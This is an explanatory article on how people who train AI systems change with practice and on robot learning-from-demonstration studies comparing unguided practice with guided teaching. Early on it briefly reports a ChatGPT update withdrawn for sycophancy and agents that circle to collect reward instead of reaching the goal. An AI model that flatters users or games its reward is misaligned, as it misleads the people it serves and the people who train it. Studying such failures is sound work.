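# How people who train AI systems change with practice, and what that does to the systems they train

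## How people teach AI systems, and how a teacher can change

Many AI systems learn what to do from people. A programmer can write a scoring rule for chess, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a neatly folded towel, so developers collect evidence from people. The person who supplies the evidence is the teacher, and the AI system or robot that uses it is the learner. The learner's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Many methods also produce a learned objective, which is an estimate of what the teacher wants, usually a reward function that assigns a number to each action or outcome.

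Teachers often do this work for weeks, during which they get quicker, tire, and change their minds about what counts as good. Most learning methods nevertheless assume a stationary teacher, one whose way of turning goals into feedback does not change. This assumption is built into the formulas that learners use, and it is easiest to see once we know what teachers supply.

### Four kinds of teaching signal

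Rani N., a 21-year-old engineering graduate in India, films herself folding a towel on a bed, then does it again on another part of the bed. She makes about 90 of these four-minute videos a day for the AI data company Objectways, according to Dawn's *Folding clothes, making coffee and sandwich* (2026). Each video is a demonstration, a recording of someone doing a task for an AI system to imitate.

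A learner can use demonstrations in two ways. In behaviour cloning, it fits a policy that predicts the person's movement from the camera image at each recorded moment. In inverse reinforcement learning, it searches for a reward function under which the person's behaviour would have been a sensible choice, then looks for a policy that earns a high reward. If the demonstrator is clumsy, behaviour cloning reproduces the clumsy movements, whereas inverse reinforcement learning may treat them as intended and, for example, infer from a mistaken detour that the person prefers the longer route.

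Evaluative feedback is reward or punishment for something the learner has just done. ChatGPT collects this feedback through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes using these clicks as an extra reward signal in an April 2025 update. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

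Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe TAMER, their framework in which a person watches an agent and rewards or punishes it as it acts. People react late, so the software spreads each signal over the last few actions. It then fits a model that predicts the reward this person would give to any action in any situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. An agent can still maximise reward without doing the task the trainer has in mind. Knox and Stone found that trainers tend to give more reward than punishment. An agent that counts rewards far in the future can therefore collect more by going round in circles than by reaching the goal, because reaching the goal ends the episode.

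A label assigns an example to a category. For example, pressing "Report spam" in Gmail labels an email as spam. According to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*, the more spam a user reports, the more efficiently Gmail identifies similar emails. A learner trained on labels typically computes a probability for each category, and training raises the probability of the category the person chose.

A preference label records which of two outputs or behaviours a person judged better. ChatGPT users supply such labels when they compare two answers side by side, and OpenAI looks at their choices when it tries out a new model on a small group of users. In training, the comparing is often done by paid raters, teachers who label or compare but do not demonstrate. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human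 feedback. Developers first fine-tune a language model on example answers. They then fit a reward model, which scores answers, to match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Finally, they adjust the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to the fine-tuned version.

### Two models of the person

To infer a person's goal from their choices, an AI system needs a model of how people choose. The standard models assume that people usually, but not always, pick what they value more. If a model assumed that people always chose perfectly, a single mistake would permanently rule out the person's true goal.

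In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its value times a number called beta:

P(action) = exp(beta × value of the action) / sum of exp(beta × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is the total reward the person can expect after taking it. Beta measures how consistently the person's choices follow their own values. If two actions are worth 1 and 0, the person picks the better one half the time at a beta of 0, about 73% of the time at a beta of 1, and more than 99% of the time at a beta of 5.

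Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that many kinds of feedback fit this model once the researcher specifies which options the person was choosing from. A comparison is a choice between two behaviours, and a demonstration is a choice from every behaviour the person could have shown. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward as a choice of what the robot just did, and a punishment as a choice of what the person had expected it to do.

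The learner then uses the formula and Bayes' rule to infer the person's goal from their choice. Suppose it starts with two equally likely goals. Under the first, action A is worth 1 more than action B, and under the second it is worth 1 less. The person picks A. A learner that sets beta to 1 raises the probability of the first goal from 50% to 73%, while a learner that sets beta to 5 raises it to more than 99%. If the person was a beginner who picked A by mistake, the second learner is now nearly certain of the wrong goal. This is the intuition behind a result in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) that overestimating beta was particularly harmful to reward inference.

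The Bradley-Terry model is the usual choice for preference labels. The probability of preferring one output is the logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and beta set to 1. If two answers have the same reward, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if their rewards differ by 3, the higher-reward answer has a 95% chance. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every answer's reward wouldn't change the predictions. Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on these differences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that the Boltzmann model's appeal is the simple loss function it gives, and that it leaves out some sources of variation in people's preferences.

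A rater who becomes more consistent with practice, without changing any opinion, produces the same comparison data as one whose opinions have grown stronger. For example, a rater with a beta of 2 who sees a gap of 1 between two answers chooses each answer as often as a rater with a beta of 1 who sees a gap of 2, so nobody can tell them apart from comparisons alone.

### Where the formulas hold the teacher still

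Neither formula includes a variable for time. In the Boltzmann model, beta and the values are the same for the first demonstration and the five-hundredth, and the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the demonstrations, so their order doesn't affect the result. If someone shuffled a year of recordings, the learner would infer the same goal, although a human observer would find the order very informative.

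Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, named this assumption and gave three everyday examples of how it can fail. A person demonstrating a robotics task gets quicker and finds better strategies. A listener does not know how much they enjoy a genre of music until they have tried it. A labeller misunderstands the instructions at first and grasps them after more examples. The usual Boltzmann formula also bases an action's value on how the environment really works, so it describes a teacher who already knows what each action will lead to, unlike a beginner with an unfamiliar joystick. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) finds that work on inferring driving preferences, exoskeleton gaits and beliefs about physics also treats people as unchanging.

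*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the assumption behind preference labels, which is that one reward function accounts for every comparison. People violate it by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and also by disagreeing with each other. A rater whose preferences change between March and June violates it too, even if those preferences are coherent in both months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk include this kind of change in the formula by letting the reward depend on the rater's condition at the time. The reward model then fits an average over all the conditions in the data. More labels will average out variations that scatter around a stable centre, but not variations that lean one way for a long time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have stress in mind, but practice seems at least as likely to cause lasting variations in one direction, because people who repeat a task probably tend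 to change in the same way.

Most systems that learn from labels also assume that the teacher does not change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) studies software that decides whether to answer a case itself or pass it to a human. Most such systems treat the human's chance of being right about a given case as fixed, but the paper lets it depend on when the case arrives. TAMER is a partial exception, because Knox and Stone conjecture that a trainer's standards shift during a session and advise giving recent feedback more weight.

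### Five things that can change

Suppose a rater who checks a chatbot's code rejects 10% of answers in the first week and 20% in the sixth. She may have learned to spot bugs that she used to miss. She may have realized that the system learns little from lenient verdicts. The chatbot may have improved, and she now expects more of it. She may have decided that working code with a muddled explanation should fail. Or she may just be tired after a long week. A manager who sees only the rejection rate can't tell which explanation is correct, and each one calls for a different response.

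If she got better at finding bugs, her skill at the task changed. Her later labels are more accurate, so the manager should keep them and recheck the early ones. When researchers collect demonstrations, they commonly let people practise before recording starts, which avoids the worst of the problem but leaves the practice attempts unused.

Teaching skill is the ability to give feedback that a particular learner learns well from, and a person can be good at a task but poor at teaching it. The clearest evidence comes from a simulation without human teachers. In *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026) scripted sets of 30 demonstrations of a robot arm grasping an object or inserting a peg. Every demonstration succeeded. In one condition the arm's path, angle of contact and timing stayed consistent, and in the others one of these varied. The researchers trained a new policy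 on each set and tested it on the task. Variation lowered the success rate by 70 percentage points on average. A person who reaches for an object from a different side each time can still lift it successfully, so more practice at lifting would not necessarily make their demonstrations more consistent, but instruction might. In *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) found that guidance improved what robots learned from novices, including on skills the training did not cover.

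A teacher's feedback may also change as the learner improves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human feedback policy-dependent, because trainers judge an action against the learner's current behaviour and may praise it early on and ignore it later. This is a sensible way to teach, so the remedy is for the learner to interpret feedback as a comparison with its own recent behaviour, rather than for the teacher to get more training or rest.

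A teacher's standard can change even if the learner stays the same. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style, the share of items one annotator called annoying rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between batches labelled on different days. It would be odd to call either rate an error. Somebody has to decide which standard the system should learn, and better statistics cannot replace that decision. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that the same reward-learning technique, run on one person at different times, may return different reward functions, and doubts that any future technique will recover a single true one.

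State covers fatigue, boredom and stress. Unlike a skill, it can recover during a short break. Mou and colleagues cite a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. They also found nine image labellers who passed the attention checks but still lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. These nine cases were hand-picked, so they show that such declines happen, but not how common they are. The evidence is even thinner for preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account of stressed raters as a hypothesis, without data from raters. Breaks and shorter shifts are the obvious remedy. Another, proposed by Mou and colleagues, is to track a person's recent accuracy and send them fewer cases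 when it is low.

Fatigue also makes the effect of practice hard to measure. Over a long session a teacher may grow both more skilled and more tired, so their accuracy could stay flat even though both changes are happening. Comparing the start of one session with the start of the next partly avoids this problem.

### Novices and experts at what?

The words "novice" and "expert" can refer to skill at a task or skill at teaching it, so the same person can be both. Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, observe that the teacher in robot learning is usually an expert at the task, but also that novice teachers often fail to give demonstrations good enough to learn from. They cite an experiment on teaching the concept of graspability, meaning whether an object fits in the hand. None of the human teachers found the best strategy, even though adults have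 a lifetime of experience with what fits in their hands.

The 20 "novices" in the human part of the 2026 study by Sun and colleagues had no prior knowledge of robotics, which is not a measure of how well they could pick up a block. In research on deferring to humans, "expert" describes a role more than a level of skill, and refers to whoever receives the cases that the software passes on. In one experiment by Mou and colleagues, the simulated expert follows the accuracy curves of crowdsourced image labellers. A finding that experts give better feedback than novices could therefore mean that task skill helps, that experience of teaching machines helps, or only that the researchers recruited two different groups of people.

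The first step is to establish whether teachers change with practice, and in which of the five respects, by measuring the same people repeatedly. This won't show whether the learned objective changes with them, because a large change in a teacher may have little effect on the learner, and a small change may have a large one. The direct test is to train systems on early and late feedback and compare the results. Better late feedback would be a reason to give practised teachers' feedback more weight than beginners', unless the teachers' standard had changed. In that case, giving the late labels more weight would mean choosing the new standard over the old one.

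## Beginners teaching a robot over five sessions

Twenty-eight students at the University of Waterloo in Canada each spent five sessions moving a robot's arm through cleaning tasks, and nobody told them how to teach it. The researchers published their first results in 2022 and a fuller analysis in 2024. Most experiments on robot teaching involve only one session per teacher, so this is a rare record of how the same beginners change with practice. The students became faster and cleaned more of the surface. The results don't show whether a robot would have learned more from their later demonstrations, because this robot only appeared to learn.

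### The cleaning experiment

Pepper, a humanoid robot, had a sponge on its left hand for this experiment. The students taught it kinesthetically, by holding its arm and moving it through the task with the arm's motors off. In the first two tasks they swept small objects such as paper clips off cutting boards on a table, and in the other two they wiped marker patterns off a whiteboard. The second task in each pair covered a larger area. The objects and patterns changed from session to session, and the researchers balanced their order across students, so easier materials can't explain better scores in later sessions.

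In a scripted speech, Pepper asked the students to clean as much as they could without overstretching the arm or knocking it against the robot's body, but did not advise them on where to hold the arm or what path to follow. The students had no time limit, and the experimenter watched from the next room through a one-way mirror. None of the students was a roboticist, although seven had programmed a robot before, mostly at high school.

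Success was the percentage of the surface that was clean when the student stopped. A researcher estimated it to the nearest 5% from unlabeled pictures in random order, without knowing which session each picture came from. A second person rated a quarter of the pictures, and their estimates agreed closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also calculated success from the positions of the arm's joints. The two measures rose and fell together, but the calculated one was lower for the table, probably because a clip that the sponge pushes can carry other clips along.

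### More cleaning in less time

| Session | Average share of surface cleaned | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5% | 27.2 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 24.0 |
| 3 | 89.7% | 20.0 |
| 4 | 89.1% | 20.5 |
| 5 | 91.2% | 18.3 |

Most of the improvement came by the third session. Many students were already close to the maximum score on the whiteboard, 100% of the board cleaned, so their scores may have stopped rising before they stopped improving. The results therefore don't show that people need three sessions to learn this. Part of the gain came from moving the arm further. In the first table task, one of the elbow joints turned through 41 degrees on average in the first session and 66 degrees in the third.

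Teaching time also fell steadily over the five sessions on the table, while on the whiteboard the main drop came after the first session. Students who used both hands took slightly longer, and each change of grip added time, but the fall across sessions remained after the researchers accounted for these two effects.

The students wore eye-tracking glasses, which showed that the share of time they spent looking at the robot's hand fell by about 1.5 percentage points per session, a figure calculated from the published standard error and t-value. An earlier experiment had found that novices look at a robot's gripper more than experts do, so the students' gaze was becoming more like that of experts. But in the researchers' statistical model, looking at the hand more was associated with more successful cleaning, so looking at it less doesn't necessarily improve teaching. The students may have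 started watching the robot's elbow and body for collisions instead, but this is a guess, because the researchers didn't track whether they looked at those areas.

After each session, the students rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 1,000. Only effort changed reliably across sessions, falling by about 18 points per session, for a total drop of roughly 7% of the scale. Mental and physical demand stayed about the same. The students seem to have found the job a little easier with practice, but the change was small compared with the change in their results.

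### Nine, fifteen and four

The students differed greatly, which the averages do not show. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to group students with similar results on the two table tasks over the five sessions.

Nine students averaged at least 80% on the table tasks in every session, and 44 of their 90 table demonstrations cleaned the board completely. Fifteen began lower and improved, mostly over the first three sessions, and each reached at least 87.5% in some later session. The remaining four did not get above 67.5% in any session.

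The groups held the arm differently. Pepper's arm has five main joints, and moving the upper arm as well as the hand makes it easier to cover a large area. The fifteen improvers seem to have discovered this. The share of teaching time they spent using both hands rose by about 5 percentage points per session, and the share they spent guiding the upper arm rose by about 7. The four who never improved used both hands about a third as much as the other students. They hardly guided the upper arm at all, and in the third session none of them touched it.

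Changes of grip are harder to interpret. The nine strongest students changed grip most often in every session, and the four weakest changed far less often in the first four sessions, which suggests that trying different grips helps. But the improvers changed grip less often as they got better, perhaps because they had found a hold that worked. The researchers hope that robots will one day use such signs to choose whom to imitate. A robot that relied on grip changes alone could confuse a student who had settled on a good grip with a student who had never looked for one.

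The algorithm formed the groups from the success scores, so we would expect the improvers' scores to rise. Some of them may just have had a bad first session. The differences in technique are more informative, because the algorithm didn't use them. But the strongest and weakest groups were too small for separate statistical tests on technique, so the researchers ran none. They also didn't tell the weakest four to hold the upper arm, so we don't know whether that advice would have helped them.

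### What the students saw, and what nobody measured

Pepper ended each session with one of three pre-recorded performances, in which it cleaned none, part or all of a table on its own, as if it had learned from the student. The experimenter chose the performance based on the student's best result on the table that day, and picked the worse one if the result fell between two categories.

This means there was no learned policy to test. The Waterloo researchers measured how well people could clean with a robot's arm, which is only an indirect measure of how well they teach. The two are related, since a robot is unlikely to learn to clean the far corner of a board from demonstrations that never reach it. But successful demonstrations can be poor teaching material if they are inconsistent, as in the simulations by Sun and colleagues. The Waterloo researchers didn't measure whether a student moved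 the arm along similar paths from one demonstration to the next.

The closing performance also gave the students rough feedback on their teaching each time, so they had a little more than practice to learn from. No comparison group went without this feedback. It probably made little difference, because students could already see how many paper clips they had left on the board. A few said afterwards that they had suspected the robot wasn't learning, since its movements didn't match theirs.

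All 28 participants were university students aged 18 to 31. The researchers note that a different population might have produced a different mix of groups. Four out of 28 is also a poor basis for estimating how many people in general would fail to improve.

### Fast and slow adapters

The second experiment, unlike the first, used the teachers' demonstrations to train a model. In *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 27 people to guide the arm of a PR2 robot to buttons on two faces of a cardboard box. One face was easy to reach, but to reach the other, the teacher had to steer the arm around the box through a tight space. Each person pressed nine buttons on each face three times, then repeated the whole task on a second day. They received no instructions on how to teach and no feedback on their performance, although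 the experimenter asked them after the first session to reflect on what they had learned.

The researchers trained a separate model on each set of nine demonstrations. Each model describes the movement in several frames of reference and combines these descriptions into a path to a given target. They then calculated whether the path would reach the target without the arm hitting the box or the robot itself, using the nine buttons from the demonstrations and 49 positions spread across the same face as targets. This measures what a model learns from a teacher's demonstrations, but leaves out whatever might go wrong on a physical robot.

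Twelve people taught well in the first session, with success rates above 80% on both faces. Sakr and colleagues call them fast adapters and the other 15 slow adapters. On the difficult face, models trained on the slow adapters' demonstrations succeeded about 49% of the time in the first session and 87% by the end of the second. The fast adapters' models had reached 90% by the end of the first session. On the 49 positions, the slow adapters' models improved from 51% to 70%, so practice helped less when the model had to generalize beyond the buttons in the demonstrations.

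As in Waterloo, the researchers grouped people by the same scores they used to measure improvement. People who score badly once tend to do better next time even if they learn nothing. By the same logic, the fast adapters should have done worse in the second session, but they improved slightly, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gain. Rest may explain part of it, because a night's sleep after practising a movement can help people perform it better. This is one reason Sakr and colleagues held the sessions on different days.

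Reported robotics experience was a weak guide to who would adapt quickly. Six of the 12 fast adapters and four of the 15 slow adapters said they had some. A model's results on the demonstrated buttons were more useful, because they predicted its results on the 49 positions. The correlation was 0.76 in the published paper and 0.85 in an earlier version by Sakr and colleagues, which used a different kind of correlation.

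For slow adapters on the difficult face, a model trained on nine good demonstrations performed 14% better than one trained on 27 demonstrations of mixed quality from both sessions. Fast and slow adapters both did poorly in their first trial. Sakr and colleagues therefore advise against training on anyone's first demonstrations, however experienced the person claims to be. They suggest up to three practice trials for fast adapters and about six for slow ones. Those numbers come from one button-pressing task and would surely differ for a task such as folding laundry.

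### When the robot really learns

In *How Do Human Users Teach a Continual Learning Robot in Repeated Interactions?*, Ayub, Mehta and colleagues (2023) describe an experiment, also at Waterloo, in which the teachers, unlike the two earlier groups, saw a robot act on what it had learned from them. Forty students taught a Fetch robot the names of 25 household objects, five in each of five sessions. A student put an object in front of the camera, typed a name and saved as many pictures as they liked. The robot trained on the pictures, and the student then tested it by asking it to point to objects on the table.

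Half the students had a robot whose software forgot old objects when it learned new ones, and its accuracy fell from 52% in the first session to 26% in the fifth. The other half had software designed to avoid this, and its accuracy barely rose with practice, from 53% in the first session to 55% in the last.

This is weaker evidence against improvement than it looks. The number of objects grew from 5 to 25, which made the robot's job harder, and students chose which objects to test, so a harder test could have hidden any improvement in their teaching. But their teaching behaviour also showed no reliable overall trend across sessions, whether measured by pictures per object, rounds of teaching or reteaching after mistakes. Ten of the 40 students gave the same name to different objects, such as "cup" for a green cup, a red cup and a mug. These names are correct in ordinary English, but they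 don't identify which object the robot should find.

The students who did change were those with the forgetful robot who had programmed robots before. By the fifth session they were saving more than 11 pictures per object, apparently to make up for the robot's failures, while the others with that robot saved about three. The extra pictures didn't noticeably help, because the software discarded old objects no matter how many pictures of them it had.

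*Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023) reported on a larger version with 60 students. The two kinds of software that kept old objects reached about 45–60% accuracy, compared with more than 90% on standard image collections or with experimenters as teachers. Practice did not close this gap, and the students' workload ratings didn't change over the five sessions.

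A likely reason practice helped so much with cleaning and so little here is that the two jobs need different skills. Moving a robot's arm is difficult, and a student can see at once which clips are still on the board. Naming a cup is easy, so success depends almost entirely on knowing what pictures the software needs, and a robot that points at the wrong cup gives little clue about that. If this is right, practice mainly improves skill at the task, and it improves teaching where clumsiness was the main obstacle. The experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

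Recent work with learning robots has not settled the question either. In *I3L* (2026), three operators with different amounts of experience supervised a robot arm as it learned to hang up mugs, and took over when it went wrong. Over three rounds of 25 attempts each, the operators' cumulative share of the work fell from 16.1% to 11.8% for one, from 34.6% to 19.9% for another and from 16.4% to 14.7% for the third. But the robot was improving at the same time, so even an operator who had learned nothing would have needed to step in less often. Training a fresh policy on each round of corrections would help to separate the operators' improvement from the robot's.

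Robot operators in industry can keep improving for much longer than five short sessions. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), by the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, reports on six people who collected robot demonstrations continuously for five to seven weeks. Their output rose from about 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. Unlike a cleaning score, output per hour isn't capped at 100%, so it could reflect their continued improvement. The team's logs suggest that output rose partly because experienced operators overlap the robot's movements, while novices tend to move one part at a time.

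The same team found that robots learn wasted movement from demonstrations. When demonstrations contained detours, the trained policies kept about 90% of the extra distance, and a policy trained on data with 80% detours worked 29% more slowly. So a teacher who learns to take a direct path should produce a more efficient robot. The team did not test this directly by comparing policies trained on data from the six operators' first and last weeks.

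*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned experiment in which people who care for older adults will teach two robot arms in a realistic home over several visits. The researchers cite the Waterloo cleaning study as their reason for the multi-visit design. The participants will include nurses, doctors, relatives and neighbours, so they should be more varied than a group of students, and on the last visit they will choose their own tasks. The robot will replay what it has learned so that they can see the result. But everyone will receive automated feedback, and half will also watch videos of an expert, so the experiment will compare two amounts of guidance and will not show the effect of practice alone. *Investigating the Impact of Experience on a User's Ability* (Moorman, Gopalan and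 colleagues, 2023) has the same limitation. It found that 28 novices became better at breaking tasks into reusable steps within a single three-hour session, but they watched an expert's solution after each task.

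## Practice alone compared with guided training

In 2026, Sun and colleagues compared robots trained on beginners' demonstrations from before and after practice, which the Waterloo cleaning study did not do. Ten beginners each gave 150 demonstrations of lifting small blocks without any advice, and then 30 more. Robots trained on their first 30 demonstrations lifted the block in 17% of attempts, and robots trained on their last 30 lifted it in 15%. Ten other beginners did the same amount of work but had visual guidance during 90 of the demonstrations. The success rate of robots trained on their demonstrations rose from 14% to 75%.

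### Choosing data for a particular learner

The guidance came from machine teaching, which means choosing the data that will best teach a given learner. The teacher starts with the model they want and looks for data that would produce it, which is the reverse of ordinary machine learning. Suppose a program has to learn that numbers above 50 are high, and it always puts its boundary halfway between the largest number labelled low and the smallest labelled high. A teacher who knows this needs only two examples, 49 (low) and 51 (high). Someone who picks numbers to label at random might need dozens to get equally close.

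In general, the teacher looks for the dataset D that solves this problem:

minimise ρ(A(D), θ*), where D contains N examples

A is the learner's training procedure, A(D) is the model it produces, θ* is the target model, and ρ measures the distance between A(D) and θ*. Aoyama and Howard used this idea in 2021 to coach novices and score their demonstrations, but their learner was a simple pendulum. The idea is harder to apply to a neural network that picks up blocks, because nobody knows in advance what the network's weights should be, so there is no θ* to compare with.

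Sun and colleagues replaced the distance with a practical test. They train a robot on the demonstrations, run it, and count how often it completes the task safely. They call this deployment-evaluated machine teaching. In principle, one could search every possible way of demonstrating a task for the one with the highest success rate. In practice, the researchers compared only the four scripted ways of demonstrating in their simulation, all of which completed the task. The robots' success rates were:

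| What varied between demonstrations | Robot's success at grasping | Robot's success at inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.5% | 62.5% |
| Path of the arm | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| Angle of contact | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Timing | 2.5% | 0.0% |

Each figure is an average over four policies, each trained on 30 demonstrations and tested ten times. The collapse probably occurs because the policy predicts the next movement from what the robot currently observes. If the gripper closes at a certain point in one demonstration and waits at the same point in another, the policy is trained on two different movements for the same observation, and 30 demonstrations include few examples of each. However, the researchers chose how much the scripted demonstrations varied, so the table doesn't show how much harm a real person's inconsistency does.

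### Ninety practice demonstrations

In the experiment with people, participants first gave 30 demonstrations of lifting a prism and 30 of lifting a cube, all without guidance. They wore a headset and picked up real objects by hand, keeping their fingertips aligned with a virtual gripper. Software converted their hand movements into movements of a robot arm. The researchers replayed the demonstrations on the real arm to check that each one completed the task.

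Both groups then did three practice rounds, with 30 prism demonstrations in each. The guided group, chosen at random, saw three cues. A tube in the air marked the recommended path, and the display turned red when the hand left it. Markers showed which faces of the object to grip and whether the gripper was within 15 degrees of vertical. A bar turned red if the hand moved at more than twice a reference speed. The unguided group practised without the cues.

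The researchers then switched the cues off and asked everyone to teach the prism and the cube again. This stage ended with a new task, picking up two objects in a set order and putting them in a bowl. The researchers trained a new policy for each person and each test, and ran it ten times on a physical arm. About two months later, the same 20 people returned and taught more new tasks, without guidance or a refresher.

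| Task, always taught without guidance | Guided group's robots | Unguided group's robots |
|---|---|---|
| Prism, before practice | 14% | 17% |
| Prism, after practice | 75% | 15% |
| Cube, before practice | 22% | 22% |
| Cube, after practice | 91% | 25% |
| Two objects in order | 55% | 0% |
| Grasping past an obstacle, two months later | 48.5% | 24.5% |
| Five kinds of fruit, two months later (average) | 84.6% | 45.6% |

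With ten people in each group, there are 100 ways to pair a guided person with an unguided one. The published test statistics imply that in all 100 pairs, the guided person improved more on the prism and the cube and had the higher-scoring robot on the two-object task. On the obstacle task, the guided person did better in about 90 pairs. Chance is very unlikely to produce differences this large, even with such small groups.

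The cube results show that the training carried over to an object not used in the practice rounds. The obstacle task tested whether the guided group had learned only to repeat one fixed path. An arm could pass the obstacle on the left or the right, and each person gave 30 demonstrations of each route. The guided group's robots went left 42.5% of the time and right 57.5%, roughly the same split as the unguided group's, but succeeded more often on both routes.

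The guided group still had an advantage after two months, but the follow-up cannot show how much they had forgotten, because the researchers did not test the same tasks right after training. The unguided group's 45.6% on fruit is surprisingly high, given their 25% on the cube. Fruit may be easier for this robot to pick up, or these people may have improved after all. The first stage did not include fruit, so there is no earlier score for comparison.

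### Why practice left the data no better

The guided group's demonstrations became more consistent on three measures, which helps to explain the results. The average difference in grip angle between two prism demonstrations fell from about 19 degrees to 4, the variance of the hand's path fell by about 85%, and the variance in timing halved. In the unguided group, the grip angle still differed by about 21 degrees after practice, and the other two measures had not improved.

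People who practise lifting a block find out only whether it went up, so they can get better at lifting it without their grip becoming more consistent. They can also feel the block slip and adjust, but the robot has to work from a cloud of coloured points.

Unguided practice can improve what a learner gets. It did in the button-pressing experiment with the PR2 robot, where the movement was hard enough for practice to remove some clumsiness. The people in the 2026 study, by contrast, were already lifting the blocks successfully at the start.

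The three cues always appeared together, so we can't tell which helped most. The researchers also didn't test the simplest alternative, telling a third group in one sentence to use the same path, grip and speed every time. If that worked nearly as well, the headset cues would be hard to justify.

### Did the unguided teachers see their robots?

The unguided group practised without seeing what a robot would learn from them. The researchers collected no data during the three practice rounds, so no robot learned from those rounds. They also don't report showing anyone a trained robot at any other stage. A person teaching a robot at home would see it fail and could try something else. The 2026 results therefore can't show what practice does for people who watch the robot learn.

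Two earlier experiments from King's College London included this kind of feedback, and it helped surprisingly little. *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill* (Zhu, Sun and Howard, 2024) describes one experiment with a simulated robot arm and another with a small physical one, with 32 people in each. Participants saw the arm in various positions and drew an arrow for each to show how it should move. The robot fitted a simple formula to the arrows, and everyone watched it play back what it had learned. The guided half also saw the correct arrow after drawing their own.

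Over eight practice rounds, the error in the guided group's robots fell by 69% in the simulation and 88% on the physical arm. After the guidance stopped, the improvement in the simulation was still 51%. On a skill that nobody had practised, the improvement was 50% in the simulation and 77% on the physical arm. These results come from a single experiment, which doesn't show how long the improvement lasts. The unguided group hardly improved. Zhu and colleagues noticed that most of them experimented with the direction of their arrows but not the length, though the error was often in the length.

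*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) compared several ways of showing people what a robot has learned. Thirty-six workers at a plant producer each had three sessions of up to 15 minutes to teach a robot arm to pull unwanted plants from a tray of 100 and drop them in a bin. The researchers measured teaching efficacy, the share of the 100 positions that the robot could handle, and teaching efficiency, which is efficacy divided by the number of demonstrations. A robot that can handle 80 positions after eight demonstrations has an efficacy of 80% and an efficiency of 10%.

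There were four groups of nine. The table shows their average efficiency in the third session.

| What the workers saw | Teaching efficiency |
|---|---|
| The robot's attempts at plants of their choice, but only after the session | 11.4% |
| The robot repeating each demonstration | 11.9% |
| The robot's attempts at plants of their choice, during the session | 13.7% |
| The robot's attempts at the four corners and the centre, after each demonstration | 27.0% |

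Across all the groups, efficiency did not reliably improve from session to session. A robot that repeats the movement it has just seen looks competent, even if it would fail everywhere else in the tray. The workers who picked their own test plants did little better, presumably because they didn't know which tests would expose a gap. The workers who saw the corners and the centre of the tray gave six demonstrations that added nothing useful, compared with 54 in the group without feedback during the session.

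But people can score higher on efficiency by stopping early. The workers who watched tests at the corners and the centre had less time to teach, because the five attempts took about two minutes. Their robots learned more from each demonstration but ended with 827 unlearned positions on the tray in total, compared with 499 for the group without feedback during the session.

The best kind of feedback probably depends on what the robot is getting wrong. *Enhancing Social Learning in Humanoid Robots Taught by Non-Expert Human Teachers*, from the University of Waterloo, found that people who could see the robot's camera view took more care to keep objects visible, and the robots learned better as a result.

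### Fewer demonstrations in better places

Sena and Howard also asked 30 people to guide a small robot arm through a simple maze, so that it could later find its way from anywhere in a starting area. Without feedback, the median efficiency was 7.6%. With a display of the starting points from which the robot would succeed or fail, it was 13.4%, an increase of 76%, though Sena and Howard report it as about 180%. Adding rules about where to demonstrate next raised the median only to 14%. Seven of the 30 people did fairly well without feedback. Most of the rest stopped before they had shown the robot enough.

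Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, used a similar maze to test whether people could learn to choose good starting points on their own. After each demonstration, their software tested the robot from 56 points and scored each one on how far from the goal the robot stopped, how often it hit an obstacle and how often it left the maze. A headset then showed 24 novices where the robot had done worst, and they gave their next demonstration there. After three rounds, the novices taught the robot without help, first in the same maze and then in a reversed version with one starting point and many goals.

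Before training, the typical participant gave six or seven demonstrations, often spread over a grid. Afterwards they gave four, mostly at the corners, and their robots covered about as much of the area as before, so coverage per demonstration rose by roughly 50–75%. The published improvements of 140–198% are larger, but like Sena and Howard's figure, they may express the new efficiency as a percentage of the old.

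The study had no unguided group, so some of the change could have come from practice alone, but the interviews suggest that the guidance mattered. One participant said that by the second training round they had realized the four corners were enough. Eight of the 24 thought they had become worse at teaching, including one who went from 16 demonstrations to four and wasn't sure four had covered the area. We should therefore be careful with studies that ask teachers whether they have improved.

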